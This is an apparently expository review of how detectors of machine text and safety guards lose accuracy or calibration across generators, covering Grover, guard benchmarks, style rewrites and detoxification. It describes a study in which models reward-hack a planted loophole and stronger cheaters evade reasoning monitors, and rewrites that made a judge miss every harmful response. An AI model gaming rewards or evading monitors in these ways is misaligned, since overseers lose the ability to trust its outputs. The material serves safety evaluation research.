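If people chose tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, the chance that all n tokens of a human article fell within the top p of the probability mass would be pⁿ. At p = 0.96, that is 1.7% for 100 tokens and about one in 700 million for 500. A long article with no improbable tokens is therefore almost certainly machine-written. Detection was hardest for p between roughly 0.94 and 0.98, where neither trace is very strong.

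To detect the missing tail, a detector has to estimate which tokens are improbable under the generator. Zellers and colleagues think this is why Grover was the best detector of Grover's own articles. On the largest generator's articles, the 355M Grover detector scored 79.5%, while BERT-Large, which is about the same size, scored 68.0%. This may also partly explain why small detectors perform poorly on text from large generators, whose probabilities they can only approximate.

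*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the tail in five open models. About 18% of the tokens that human writers chose were outside the model's top ten, and 8% were outside the nucleus at p = 0.9. Generator size had no significant effect on detectability in three of four model families, but in the GPT-2 family larger models were harder to detect. Sampling settings had a clear effect. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that changing only the penalty for repeating words reduced AUROC from nearly perfect to practically zero. A comparison of generator sizes therefore has to fix the sampling settings or search over them, as the Grover experiment did.

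Traces like these can't help a safety filter much, because a generator's harmful and harmless outputs go through the same sampler, which cuts off the low-probability tail in both.

### Training on the previous model's text

Zellers and colleagues also tested how well a detector could identify text from the 1.5B generator when trained on only a few of its articles. They filled the rest of the 5,000 machine-written training examples with text from a smaller Grover. With 16 to 256 articles from the 1.5B generator and the rest from the 355M one, accuracy was about 78%. Without the smaller model's text, it stayed around 50%, which is chance. As the share from the 1.5B generator grew, accuracy rose to about 92%.

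An accuracy of 78% corresponds to a separation (d) of 1.5, and 92% to 2.8. Training on the predecessor's text plus a handful of new examples therefore achieved a bit more than half the separation that full training data did.

Something similar happened this year with much stronger models. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents detectors for mathematical papers and tests them on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out too late to be included in the original training data. Detection rates were clearly lower than for older models, and Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged at most a quarter of the passages. Retraining on a small amount of text from the two new models noticeably improved detection.

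Garcés Arias and colleagues found almost no such loss. They trained a simple classifier on text from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, using only how predictable the text is and how varied its wording is. On five newer open models its AUROC averaged 0.949, within 0.002 of classifiers trained on those models' own text. The conflict with *SnapJudge* may be smaller than it looks, because *SnapJudge* sets its threshold so that one human passage in 20,000 raises a false alarm. At a threshold that strict, a classifier with a good AUROC can still miss a lot of machine-written text. The newer models in the GPT2-XL test were also far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

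### Newer generators, and larger ones

*From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) ran a similar test to Grover's with about 50 generators of up to 70 billion parameters. It kept the detector's architecture fixed and trained a separate copy on each generator's text. Larger generators were generally harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on text from small generators. Training on text from very large generators made detectors better at detecting other large generators but worse at detecting small ones. The study used the same group of sampling settings for every generator, so part of the trend could come from those settings suiting some sizes better than others.

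Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to a fixed filter in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. They asked 15 general-purpose language models to judge 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from each of the same 15 models. The detectors were not trained on a particular generator, and the human texts were always the same. Each detector's false alarm rate is therefore the same for every generator, and only its scores on the machine-written texts can vary.

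| Detectors released | False alarms | Misses, 2023–24 generators | Misses, 2024–25 generators | Misses, 2026 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The newest detectors missed more than twice as often on text from the 2026 generators as on text from the 2024–25 ones. The oldest detectors show no such effect, but they could hardly tell human text from AI text to begin with. The detector's age mattered much more than the generator's, and detectors are still improving. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested 72 models from the past two years and found no plateau.

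The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a mean accuracy of 99.2%, but its worst result, 94.2%, was on its own text. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent advantage across the 15 models in detecting their own text, so Grover's ability to detect its own text may not carry over to models that work from a prompt without special training.

Yuan and colleagues sorted models by release date, which mixes size with everything else that changed. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) compares sizes within two model families, using one detector built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.977 on text from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.950 on text from the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B, as the Grover grid would suggest. With OpenAI's open models, the larger model's text was easier to detect. The mean gap between the scores of machine and human texts was 1.52 for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.43 for GPT-OSS-120B.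 At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 37% of the smaller model's texts and 86% of the larger one's.

The larger model's text was much further from human text, as measured by this detector. Grover learned only to predict news articles, and a better predictor writes more like its training data. But developers train chat models further to give answers that people like or that solve problems, and a larger chat model may well end up with a more distinctive style.

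### Resembling human text and resembling harmless text

As a pure imitator such as Grover improves, the distributions of a detector's scores for human and generated text must overlap more. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that in the limiting case, where generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class.

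Even there, detection accuracy doesn't move steadily toward the limit. Aczel and colleagues trained the same type of image generator, at a fixed size, on 19 datasets and measured how well six detectors recognised its images. Average accuracy was 76% to 82% on the four simplest datasets, such as handwritten digits, which the generator copied almost perfectly. It reached 98% to 99% on several datasets of medium complexity and mostly fell on the most complex ones, to 85% on photographs of food. This drop was mainly due to the small detectors. On the food photographs, the smallest detector scored 57.7%, while the largest, which the researchers fine-tuned from a pretrained network, scored 99.9%.

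Imitating human writing more closely does not force a generator's harmful and harmless outputs to become more alike, because they differ in content. A perfect imitator would produce bomb instructions that differ from cake recipes exactly as much as the human originals do. The filter would then separate the two as well as it separates human text, which could be well or poorly. A filter trained on human examples might even improve as the generator's text came to resemble them.

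The analogy works better when the bad output is a failed or faked version of the good one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Checking an answer is a judgement about content, and stronger generators still made it harder. As a filter for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' mistakes often included obvious contradictions, while the stronger models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

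The checkers also accepted correct answers slightly more often when the generator was stronger. Misses rose while false alarms fell, so part of the change may be a shift of both bell curves that a new threshold could correct. Zhou and colleagues collected only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell from their data how much of the separation between the curves remained.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, is closer to a safety problem. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a planted loophole, such as a checker that accepted any negative number. They then tested whether monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters could detect the cheating from the models' written reasoning. Larger monitors did better, though the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than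 the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch, even though all of them were much smaller than the largest monitor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of the stronger models' reasoning.

Some of these hacks left very little for a monitor to find. For example, a model could solve the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Wang and colleagues instead cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model answer at once, and measured how early its answers earned the reward. A model using a loophole can usually earn the reward long before it finishes its written reasoning. On the mathematics problems, this method beat the 72-billion-parameter monitor by more than 65%.

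## One guard, ten generators: how reliability depends on who wrote the text

The judges in the experiments of Zhou, Wang and their colleagues looked for wrong answers and cheating. Liu and colleagues instead tested nine safety guards, without retraining them, on responses from ten chat models. They measured each guard's errors and calibration separately for each chat model, which is close to replacing the generator behind a fixed filter. The results differ widely between generators, but much of the difference may come from how often each one wrote something harmful, a rate Liu and colleagues don't report.

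### Confidence near 100%

A guard's confidence is the probability of the label it picks, "safe" or "unsafe", so it ranges from 50% to 100%. At 90% confidence, the log-odds score is 2.2 away from the 50% threshold. Meta's Llama Guard 1 and Llama Guard 3, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. NVIDIA's two Aegis guards and MD-Judge made less extreme predictions, and MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE on responses.

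A large margin from an overconfident guard is weak evidence that its verdict is correct. Suppose a guard is 95% confident in a group of verdicts, but only 75% of them are correct. That confidence gives a margin of 2.9, while a guard whose confidence matched this accuracy would have a margin of 1.1.

Guards can reach such scores on very little evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 1 a blank prompt, it put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time and recomputed the score at each step. Guards that predict a verdict directly often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty when one suspicious phrase, such as "credit card details", appeared. Moving that phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

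### The ten generators

Liu and colleagues compared generators using responses from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Many of the requests had been modified by attacks designed to get past the generators' safety training. The table shows results for three of the nine guards, with generators ordered by Llama Guard 3's F1.

| Generator | Responses | Llama Guard 1: F1, ECE | Llama Guard 3: F1, ECE | WildGuard: F1, ECE |
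|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 69 | 44.4%, 10.5% | 60.0%, 27.4% | 80.0%, 17.0% |
| Baichuan2 | 64 | 57.8%, 26.9% | 73.8%, 33.7% | 82.0%, 22.1% |
| OpenChat | 38 | 60.6%, 40.3% | 76.4%, 34.2% | 88.9%, 25.4% |
| Koala | 59 | 74.6%, 27.4% | 77.5%, 36.5% | 81.6%, 37.3% |
| Orca2 | 65 | 62.7%, 26.4% | 82.2%, 27.3% | 84.8%, 20.1% |
| Qwen | 62 | 66.7%, 23.0% | 82.4%, 17.1% | 91.3%, 9.2% |
| Vicuna | 68 | 64.0%, 28.0% | 83.3%, 20.5% | 89.9%, 11.2% |
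| Solar | 45 | 54.2%, 49.4% | 84.1%, 31.0% | 88.5%, 15.5% |
| Zephyr | 33 | 72.7%, 38.5% | 87.7%, 23.1% | 94.5%, 21.3% |
| Starling | 37 | 66.7%, 46.3% | 91.2%, 27.6% | 92.5%, 18.6% |

Llama Guard 3's F1 ranges from 60.0% on Llama2's responses to 91.2% on Starling's, and its ECE ranges from 17.1% on Qwen's to 36.5% on Koala's. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise poorly when trained on a single model's responses. NVIDIA trained the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, and Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models. WildGuard and HarmBench's two classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of generators and did better overall.

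The Aegis results fit this explanation. Both Aegis guards had their three highest F1 scores on OpenChat, Starling and Zephyr, all built on Mistral 7B. But Llama Guard 1 had its lowest F1 on Llama2, the generator that should have been most familiar to it. Eight of the nine guards did worst on Llama2, including the three with diverse training data.

A simpler explanation is that Llama2, which refuses readily, wrote few harmful responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of harmful items that the guard catches and the share of flagged items that are really harmful. The second share falls when harm is rare, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. ECE changes too. Take a guard with a 50% miss rate, a 10% false alarm rate and 95% confidence in every verdict, which is roughly how Llama Guard 1 behaves:

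| Share of responses that are harmful | Accuracy | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 42% | 9% |
| 70% | 62% | 65% | 33% |

The shares are invented, but the results resemble Llama Guard 1's actual figures for Llama2 (44.4% and 10.5%) and Starling (66.7% and 46.3%). The guard in the example recognises harm equally well in both rows.

But prevalence can't fully explain the differences in F1, because the guards rank the ten generators differently. Llama Guard 1 had its second-lowest F1 on Solar, where Llama Guard 3 had its third-highest. If each guard's error rates were constant across generators, F1 would rise with the harmful share for every guard, and their rankings would match.

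Some of that disagreement could be noise. With 40 responses, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated guard's 40 verdicts fell evenly into four bins, and each verdict had an 80% chance of being right, the measured ECE would average about 10%.

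The table provides little evidence about scale either, because all ten generators date from 2023 and Liu and colleagues group them by name, not by size. They also tested the guards on three stronger proprietary models' responses to the same requests. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses, and seven of the nine were below 1% on Claude 2's. The attacks had failed, so the guards saw clear refusals, which are easy to classify. These results support the idea that better safety training widens the margins of harmless outputs, but they give no information about the harmful text that GPT-4 would write if an attack succeeded.

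*ExpGuard* (2026) tests the effect of training text more directly. The researchers built a guard for specialised fields, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral to write the compliant responses in its training data. They then replaced that model with a 24-billion-parameter one, keeping the proportions of safe and unsafe examples the same. The guard's F1 on their specialist test rose from 92.7%, but its performance on public benchmarks fell slightly. They think it fell because many public benchmarks contain text from older or smaller models, whose style is closer to that of the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the smaller model for their main dataset. If they are right, a guard can look worse on public benchmarks because its training data resemble the output of newer generators.

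### What temperature scaling can fix

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, divides a guard's log-odds by a constant T. For the guard with 95% confidence and 75% accuracy, a T of 2.7 lowers the log-odds from 2.9 to 1.1 and the confidence to 75%.

Temperature scaling leaves decisions unchanged at a threshold of 50%, but it can change them at other thresholds. If the operator blocks at 90%, an output that scored 95% before scaling now scores 75% and gets through. Raising the threshold to 99.7% on the unscaled scores would have had exactly the same effect. Scaling gives the operator better-calibrated probabilities, but the operator could already get the same combinations of misses and false alarms by moving the threshold.

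Choosing T also requires labelled examples, preferably of the kind of text the guard will classify. Liu and colleagues first fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that value throughout. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, mostly by one to three percentage points, and rose for MD-Judge. They then fitted T on 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of their benchmarks. On that benchmark's test responses, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 11.1% without scaling, 13.0% with the temperature from XSTest and 8.6% with the temperature from WildGuardMix. An operator who changes generators would therefore do well to label some of the new model's outputs and fit T again.

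Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are off by a constant, because it doesn't shift them. Contextual calibration tries to estimate the needed shift without labels, using the probabilities the guard assigns when the input has no content. This improved calibration for most guards on prompts but often worsened it on responses. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses rose from 24.0% to 30.6%. This may be because it assigned "safe" a probability of 98.8% when the prompt and response were blank. Correcting for that bias means flagging any response to which the guard assigns more than a 1.2% probability of harm.

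Temperature scaling also cannot separate tied scores, because it divides them by the same constant. This limits how much it can help the reasoning models that Ovalle and colleagues tested, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. Na's guard scores an exchange without reasoning first. It measures how similar the exchange is to several learned reference points for safe and for harmful text and combines the similarities smoothly, so its scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

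### Scoring the request instead of the response

Some guards' ratings of a response depend partly on the prompt, even when the guard is told to classify only the response. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 that instruction and replaced the responses with a blank space. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one.

Lek and colleagues tested this by attaching the same real, safe response to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The effect almost vanished in two guards that use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the request also reversed 5% to 15% of verdicts on unchanged responses,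 depending on the guard. People checked 150 of these reversals and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

This dependence on the request would distort any comparison of generators. If a new model answers harmful requests more safely, a guard that partly scores the request will still flag many of its safe answers. These false alarms will hide part of the improvement.

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built to score the text itself under each label, was less sensitive to the request, with an increase of 6 points. Its average ECE of 8.75% was the lowest of the 13 guards they compared, but Llama Guard 3, a much older guard, was close at 9.51%. LLaDA-Guard wasn't the best calibrated on every dataset. On BeaverTails responses, for example, its ECE was 14.2%, against 12.0% for Qwen3Guard.

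Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which can't be caught by looking for small margins. LLaDA-Guard made few of these errors. Qwen3Guard made many more, even though it was slightly better at ranking unsafe text above safe text. The comparison doesn't separate results by generator, so we can't tell from it whether LLaDA-Guard would stay as well calibrated on text from a different generator.

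### Human labels for four newer generators

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges' verdicts with human labels on text from newer generators. Judges are classifiers that researchers use to decide whether an attack worked, and many are guard models. The study describes three kinds of distribution shift that can cause errors in their verdicts. Model shift occurs when researchers check a judge on one model's outputs and then use it on another's, which may have a different style. Attack shift occurs when an attack distorts the text that a model writes. Data shift comes from differences in subject matter. Propaganda, for instance, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

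The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B, both directly and through four automated attacks. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The four automated judges were Llama Guard 3, an Aegis guard, a HarmBench classifier and a model called JailJudge.

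On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the HarmBench classifier's average accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied by generator. With direct requests, the classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. In the model with two bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.64 means the centers of the curves are only half a standard deviation apart. A filter with that separation and a 5% false alarm rate would miss 87% of harmful outputs.

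These numbers come from an unusually hard sample. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. Suppose a generator writes 900 plain refusals and 100 ambiguous answers. A judge that is right about every refusal and 55% of the ambiguous answers has an overall accuracy of 95.5%, but on the ambiguous answers alone it looks like a coin flip. The selection also left out harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. (The paper gives the number of harmful outputs as 1,437 and their share as 78%, when 1,437 is about 22% of the total. The accuracy figures use the balanced subset, so this doesn't affect them.)

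The larger generators' outputs were slightly easier to judge than the smaller ones', the opposite of the pattern in the Grover experiment. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, since it comes from four models in three families. The human labels also didn't reflect whether harmful instructions would work, which is part of what makes a capable model dangerous. People rated whether the model complied, so a working answer from a strong model and a broken one from a weak model could both be labeled harmful.

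Using several judges at once did not solve the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Shared errors can also limit the benefit of stacking filters. Two filters that each miss 20% of harmful outputs would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but the full 20% if they missed the same outputs.

### The same content in another style

Switching to a new generator can change a guard's scores even if the outputs are just as harmful as before. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with 100 responses, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels matched them at least 99% of the time.

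Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate, but the storytelling style caused many more misses for three of them. The table compares the original responses with the stories. The last column uses the two error rates to estimate d, the separation between the bell curves, assuming the curves have equal spreads.

| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Separation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
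| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 1.9 → 1.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 2.9 → 3.0 |

For the first three judges, misses rose and false alarms fell, which would happen if the storytelling style lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless text. ShieldGemma separated the two almost as well as before, so a lower threshold could have undone most of the damage. The HarmBench classifier lost about a quarter of its separation, which changing the threshold can't restore. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly the other way. Each rate is based on only 50 responses, so WildGuard's increase is from one miss to six.

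Llama Guard 3 was right about 92% of the original responses, although it was also one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This gap shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on which outputs researchers choose to label. Good results on ordinary text don't guarantee robustness. When Eiras and colleagues altered the outputs to mislead the judges but left the harmful content in place, WildGuard went from missing one of the 50 harmful responses to missing all of them.

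Smaller changes in wording also shift the scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that scores varied more between paraphrases of the same response for smaller guards than for larger ones. Training the guards to score paraphrases consistently reduced this variation and improved their calibration.

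## Detoxified language models: when a high score stops meaning harm

Safety training a language model can change what a filter's high scores mean, even if the filter stays the same. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared a toxicity classifier's scores with human ratings as they made a language model less and less toxic. Both the model and the classifier are now outdated, but the problem the study found still affects current guards.

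### Three ways to detoxify a model

The generator was a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on web text, that could only continue a piece of writing. The classifier was the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

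Welbl and colleagues tried three interventions, separately and together. First, they deleted every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Second, they filtered outputs with a separate BERT-based classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the system returned the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Third, they adjusted the model's internal activations as it wrote to steer it towards text that a small toxicity classifier rated as harmless.

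The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings from the web. The model wrote 25 short continuations of each opening, and the table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Training and output filters | 1% | 1% | 8% |
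| Both filters and steering | 0% | 1% | 8% |

### How people rated the high scorers

People then rated 300 longer continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. High scores had become rare, so the researchers made sure that 45 of the 300 texts in each set scored 0.75 or above.

The interventions did reduce toxicity, since the average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score. But after strong interventions, raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 harmless. The paper charts the averages for these texts without printing the values, but Welbl and colleagues write in a summary of the work that the average human score fell close to zero (0 is harmless and 1 is toxic) while the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85. With a threshold of 0.75, the output margin was therefore about 0.6 in log-odds both before and after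 detoxification.

Some of these errors are hard to explain. A description of a beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95.

In the paper, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores over the whole range was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 after the strictest training filter and 0.17 with the output filter added. Adding steering as well brought it back to 0.49, so agreement didn't simply decline as the interventions got stronger.

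The samples were also small in the top band, which matters most. With all three interventions, only three texts remained there. Even if half of all such texts were toxic, all three would be harmless one time in eight. The other versions provide better evidence, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

### Rarer harm, more wrong flags

As with medical tests for rare diseases, a classifier's flags become less reliable as toxic text gets rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. The share of flags that are right is called precision. If π is the prevalence of toxic text, s the share of toxic text that the classifier catches and q its false alarm rate, then

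precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

Take a classifier that catches 90% of toxic text and flags 1% of harmless text, and give it 10,000 outputs:

| Prevalence | Toxic outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The calculation is easier in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by s/q, which is 90 here. At 10% prevalence the odds go from 1:9 to 10:1, and at 0.5% they go from 1:199 to about 1:2.2. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that at 1% prevalence this ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows that at 0.1% prevalence, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8% to 47%.

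Real detectors behave this way too. One detector in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were genuine cases. On a third, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted.

If detoxification only makes harmful outputs rarer, the filter's precision drops, but it misses the same fraction of harmful outputs, so less harm gets through. The drop in precision is therefore no reason to distrust the filter. The operator may still want to stop treating each flag as a probable violation, for example when deciding whether to suspend a user.

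### Why prevalence can't explain everything

The interventions made toxic text rarer, which must explain part of the DeepMind result. But if nothing else had changed, the classifier would have flagged harmless text at the same rate as before, and the overall share of text flagged could not have fallen below that rate.

The flags fell too far for that. When the model wrote up to 100 tokens without a prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 texts scored above 0.5 was 12% for the standard model and less than 0.5% after the strictest training filter. The 25 texts are independent, so if x is the share of texts that score above 0.5,

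1 − (1 − x)²⁵ = 0.12, which gives x ≈ 0.5%.

By the same calculation, the share after filtering is below 0.02%. If the false alarm rate were unchanged, it would also have to be below 0.02%, so at least 96% of the standard model's flags would have been right.

Perspective's precision was probably below 85%. Its scores averaged about 0.85 among texts above 0.75, so the average for all flagged texts, those above 0.5, must be lower. If the scores were accurate probabilities, fewer than 85% of the flags would be right. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so the true figure for ordinary web text is probably lower still. With that many wrong flags, the training filter probably lowered the scores of harmless text too, which reduced the false alarm rate. Precision could still fall because the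 share of toxic text fell even faster.

The flagged texts also changed in subject matter. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's texts that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% after the strictest training filter. As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, but this could produce such a large jump only if at least 86% of the original flags had been correct. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so the change wasn't limited to false alarms.

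The data therefore suggest a real shift in the text that scores above the threshold, in addition to the change in prevalence. The paper doesn't estimate how much toxic text scored below the threshold in each version, so the data don't show what happened to the miss rate.

However, there is good reason to expect a higher miss rate, because a training filter removes only the toxic text that its classifier recognises. For example, the filter with a 7.0% miss rate easily recognises all but 5% of harmful outputs. If new training eliminates nine-tenths of the easily recognised outputs and none of the rest, the number of harmful outputs falls by about 85%, but the number that get through falls by only 28%, so the miss rate rises to 35%.

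If this happened in the DeepMind experiment, the classifier used in an intervention should have lost the most agreement with human raters. The evidence is mixed. When Perspective filtered the training data, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30 at the strictest threshold, while the BERT classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when the BERT classifier filtered the standard model's outputs, its correlation rose slightly to 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35.

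All the detoxified models had the same number of parameters, so these results don't directly show any effect of size. They are relevant to scale only to the extent that developers train newer models more heavily to avoid text that classifiers flag, for instance through reinforcement learning against a guard model.

### Text by and about marginalised groups

A classifier's false alarms can also damage the generator if developers use the classifier to filter training data. Perspective tends to give high scores to harmless text that mentions certain identities, so a strict filter removes a lot of it. Filtering at a threshold of 0.05 made the model worse at predicting text overall, to about the level of a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Its predictions got worse by a larger amount for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and for tweets in African-American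 English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues similarly found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxification made models less useful on language used by marginalised groups. Raters in the DeepMind study noticed almost no loss of grammar or clarity, so ordinary quality checks could easily miss the drop in usefulness.

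The classifier also exaggerated the difference between dialects in the model's own writing. The researchers used tweets as prompts and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The Perspective figures are the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, and the human figures are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and dialect of the prompt | Perspective | Human rating |
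|---|---|---|
| Standard, African-American English | 72% | 0.11 |
| Standard, White-aligned English | 59% | 0.10 |
| Filtered, African-American English | 22% | 0.02 |
| Filtered, White-aligned English | 14% | 0.04 |

The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they show no clear difference between the dialects in either model.

### Newer models and guards

Knowledge editing, a more recent detoxification method, changes a model's weights to suppress a particular harmful answer. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash as their safety classifier and found that low scores can mislead too. After strong editing, several of the models they tested produced mostly repetitive text like "Car. Car. Car." The classifier correctly counted this as safe, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to refuse.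 Only Qwen2-7B gave harmless answers without noticeable repetition, and a different editing method made it repeat itself as well.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested a current guard, Qwen3Guard, on a model that became less safe. They fine-tuned the 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya Global on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, which can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Qwen3Guard then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three judged a larger share harmful after fine-tuning, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's.

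The published counts also show how the guard's errors changed. Each cell of the table gives the count before and after fine-tuning. The first row combines two readings by one of the researchers, and the other rows come from two of the outside readers.

| Reader | Safe answers that the guard flagged | Unsafe answers that the guard passed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 of 245 → 15 of 224 | 6 of 11 → 3 of 20 |
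| Outside reader A | 3 of 124 → 8 of 98 | 17 of 26 → 7 of 52 |
| Outside reader B | 6 of 138 → 17 of 111 | 6 of 12 → 3 of 39 |

False alarms became more common and misses less common by every reader's count. This would happen if fine-tuning raised the guard's scores for both safe and unsafe answers. A higher threshold could then undo part of the change. Nikkumbh and colleagues recorded the guard's labels but not its scores, so their data can't confirm that the scores rose.

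The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The outside readers' sample included every prompt on which the guard's verdict had changed, which exaggerates the differences. The researcher knew which result the team expected and could often guess from an answer's length which version had written it. Still, the guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts. Nobody read those answers, and a few may have been harmful, but the increase is further evidence that the false alarm rate depends on which model wrote the answers.

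Safety judges sometimes miss harm more often than they raise false alarms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked the verdicts of its judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 responses, half of which the judge had called unsafe. People disagreed with 14 verdicts, and in 13 of those cases the judge had missed harm. This made the paper's safety training look less effective than it was, because the less safe models produced more harmful responses for the judge to miss. However, the sample mixed responses from models with and without safety training, so it doesn't show whether the judge's errors changed with training.

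Current guards still react to misleading words. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists "lexical collisions" among the main kinds of error its developers had to correct. They first tried relabelling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe in the training data. This halved the false alarm rate, but the share of harmful text the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe response with an unsafe one of similar length and vocabulary, so that the guard had to learn the difference in content.

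### The end of Perspective

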